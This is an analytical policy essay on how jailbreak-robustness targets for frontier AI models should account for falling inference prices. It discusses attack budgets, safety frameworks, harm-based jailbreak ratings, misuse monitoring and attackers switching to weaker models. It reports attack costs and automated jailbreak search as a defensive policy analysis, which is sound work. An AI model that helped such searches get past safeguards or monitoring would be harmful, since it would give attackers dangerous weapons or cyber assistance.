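Timm and colleagues published a *Minimal Standard for Safeguards* with their test results. It requires developers to use reasonable, state-of-the-art safeguards, so that no known or easily discovered jailbreak from a defined set reliably gets dangerous help with weapons or cyberattacks. The set is the one FAR.AI used in its test, which leaves out searches that adapt to the model's replies. They describe the standard as a minimum, so a model may meet it and still be insecure, but failing it means the model lacks defences that other companies already use.

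The standard doesn't specify an attacker's budget. FAR.AI plans to revise the standard as attacks and defences improve, so the requirements will probably become stricter, based on FAR.AI's judgement rather than a formula.

Developers' safety frameworks describe attackers mostly by their skill or resources. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies with such frameworks. In OpenAI's 2025 framework, a model reaches the "High" level for biology if it could help a novice with basic technical training create a known threat. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework refers to attackers with low to medium resources. Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. According to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, a model passes the lower threshold if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and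 the higher one if it could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon.

These thresholds determine when a model needs strong safeguards, but not how many tries the safeguards must withstand. Davies and colleagues come closer to specifying a budget when they note that Anthropic designed its Constitutional Classifiers to resist less skilled attackers, who may be able to afford fewer queries. That assumption weakens as prices fall. Someone with $1,000 can pay for about 21,000 flagship tries at 4.8 cents each, and could pay for 210,000 after a tenfold price cut. A developer that promises protection against attackers with few resources therefore has to keep recalculating how many tries they can afford.

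The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Those who sign its safety and security chapter agree to make their safeguards robust enough under adversarial pressure, including jailbreaking, and to leave a safety margin when judging whether a risk is acceptable, in case someone gets around the safeguards. The chapter is more specific about theft of a model's weights, requiring developers to state which attackers their security should stop, taking into account the current and expected capabilities of their models. A similar rule for jailbreaks could naturally include an attacker's budget.

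AISI's *Principles for Evaluating Misuse Safeguards of Frontier AI Systems* recommends best practices for justifying a claim that safeguards are good enough, including a plan for continued assessment after release. AISI also provides a template for developers. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, which AISI presented in May 2025, gives an example of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In it, a hypothetical developer has testers estimate the effort needed to get past the safeguards, then puts the result into a model of how many attackers that effort would deter. The developer keeps updating the estimate after release and acts if the risk becomes too high.

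None of these documents includes an attacker's budget that rises over time. The example safety case would be the easiest to adapt, because the developer could recalculate the effort at current prices whenever it updates the risk estimate.

### Whether a rising target is achievable

The argument for raising the target is that a test result goes out of date even if nobody changes the model. If attempts got 5 to 10 times cheaper each year, a model that only just earned FAR.AI's strong rating in July 2026, with an attack cost of $5,000, would fall to the weak rating, below $500, in 12 to 17 months. A customer or regulator still relying on the original rating would then overestimate the model's protection.

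One objection is that developers can't increase robustness as predictably as cryptographers can add bits to a key. Timm and colleagues attribute the strongest safeguards in their test to more than a year of repeated improvement, starting with Anthropic's classifiers in May 2025 and OpenAI's layered defences in July 2025. Nobody could have calculated in advance how many more attempts attackers would need as a result.

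The strictness of a safeguard classifier is the closest equivalent to key length in cryptography. Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless, and it widened this safety margin for Fable 5. In June, it trained another classifier to stop a newly reported jailbreak. The classifier blocked that technique over 99% of the time, but it also wrongly flagged more requests during routine coding. Adding one bit to a key doubles the work of a brute-force attack and barely affects honest users. Making a classifier stricter inconveniences them immediately, and its effect on unreported jailbreaks is unknown.

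Training can also produce large gains, but their size is hard to determine. In OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If every attempt had the same chance of success, the average number of attempts needed would rise from 2.4 to 11.8, almost enough to offset a fivefold price cut. This comparison probably overstates the gain. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), attacker models wrote the prompts in a similar set of tests specifically to break earlier GPT models, so those models were bound to do badly.

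These are good reasons not to promise a fixed percentage improvement every year, but weaker reasons not to set a dollar target, since a developer can measure whether it meets the target without knowing in advance how to do so. A price cut makes testing cheaper as well as attacks, so the developer can keep up without a bigger testing budget. If the tests find a universal jailbreak, the developer can delay the release, restrict access, or fix the problem and test again.

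OpenAI already reports robustness in a form that would suit this approach. In one of its tests, attackers adapt to GPT-6 Astra's replies over several turns, and the model passes at a budget of *n* attempts only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. If each attempt had an independent 0.1% chance of success, the model would pass about 90% of the time at 100 attempts but only 37% at 1,000. After a tenfold price cut, an attacker who could previously afford 100 attempts could make 1,000 for the same money, and a full curve of pass rates by number of attempts would show the effect. However, OpenAI runs this test on the model without its production classifiers, so the curve doesn't show how much effort a real attacker would need.

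### Whether the target should follow harm instead

Some developers and policy analysts focus on what a jailbreak makes possible, and the case of Fable 5 shows why. Anthropic released the model on June 9, 2026. Amazon researchers then got it to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. On June 12, the US government barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone until July 1. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that OpenAI was also asked to limit its GPT-5.6 rollout to vetted partners.

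Anthropic found that several less capable models, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. Every model it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, and CNAS described the severity as contested while talks were still under way. But if Anthropic is right, the jailbreak gave attackers almost nothing new, and it would hardly have mattered whether finding it cost $10 or $10,000.

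In July, Anthropic published a draft scale for rating cyber jailbreaks from 0 to 4. The rating combines four scores: how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond their existing tools, how many kinds of task it works on, how easily they can turn it into an attack, and how easily they can obtain it. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools is rated 0 whatever its other scores. In one of Anthropic's examples, a jailbreak gets a model to find Log4Shell, a notorious software flaw. That jailbreak would have been serious in December 2021, before anyone could detect the flaw, but would be rated 0 today because every scanner detects it.

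On this view, the robustness a model needs can fall over time. AISI found that recent open-weight models matched the cyber performance of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Once an open-weight model can do the same work, an attacker has little reason to jailbreak the closed one. If prices fall 5- to 10-fold a year, they fall about 1.7- to 3.8-fold in four to seven months. A closed model that starts at four times its dollar target could therefore stay above the target until open-weight models match its cyber abilities. The margin would need to be larger for abilities that take longer to match, such as writing the most difficult exploits.

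Falling prices remain a problem under the harm-based approach. Under Anthropic's proposal, a jailbreak scores low on ease of use if it takes skilled prompting and many retries, and low on availability if it takes specialist knowledge to find. Cheap automated search makes retries less of an obstacle and can replace some of the skill. The same jailbreak could therefore deserve a higher rating next year even if it produced the same answers. Anthropic allows for changes in attackers' tools when it measures what a jailbreak adds. It would make sense to allow for cheaper search as well.

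The possible harm should determine the attack budget that safeguards must withstand, which might be $1,000 for ordinary fraud and far more for a biological weapon. Inference prices then determine how many queries that budget buys. A developer that considers only harm might choose the right budget but test with last year's number of attempts, which is too few if prices have fallen.

### Detection and the weakest model

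A provider might protect the public better by catching searches early than by making each attempt less likely to succeed. OpenAI uses refusals and classifiers, but it also looks for misuse after it occurs and disrupts the people behind it. For Astra, it also improved the safeguards' use of context from other conversations and trained the model to refuse more requests from users it has flagged as potentially high risk. Such a system would have many chances to detect BPJ, which makes hundreds of thousands of queries.

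If monitoring reliably stopped every search after 2,000 queries, it would hardly matter whether an attacker could afford 200,000 or 2 million. A robustness target that ignored monitoring could then push a provider towards stricter classifiers, which inconvenience honest users, when better account reviews would do more good. But monitoring can't fully replace resistance, because it works poorly against short searches, and a jailbreak that someone else has already found may need only one query. A target based on the full cost to break would let the provider choose how to raise that cost, whether through refusals, classifiers, account checks or monitoring.

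The hardest objection to answer is that attackers can switch to another model. If the developers of the two strongest models in FAR.AI's test made them ten times as expensive to break, an attacker who could use any of the models would still pay $102 for a chemical-domain jailbreak on Grok 4.5. Raising that price to $5,000 would do much more to stop the attacker, and it should also be easier, since other companies already have safeguards at that level. For most kinds of misuse, a minimum for all developers is therefore more urgent than a rising target for the best.

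A rising robustness target makes the most sense for a model that can do something dangerous that its rivals can't, for as long as that lead lasts. An attacker who needs that ability can't switch to a rival, so the model's own safeguards determine the cost of the attack. GPT-6 Astra may be an example, since OpenAI says it is the first model to reach the company's "Critical" level for cybersecurity.

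Someone would also have to set and update a common minimum. Gleave writes in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that developers dispute how serious reported jailbreaks are and decide for themselves when to update their safeguards. Anthropic wants a shared voluntary standard that governments would later turn into regulation for all frontier developers. CNAS proposes that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and National Security Agency meet developers monthly to review whether attackers or defenders are ahead. CNAS doesn't mention token prices, but these meetings could also review what a given budget now buys an attacker. Cryptographers can set key lengths decades ahead because they have a reasonable forecast of computing costs and a cheap way to add protection. Developers have neither for jailbreaks, so a target they recalculate every few months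 is probably more useful than a schedule that runs to 2030.
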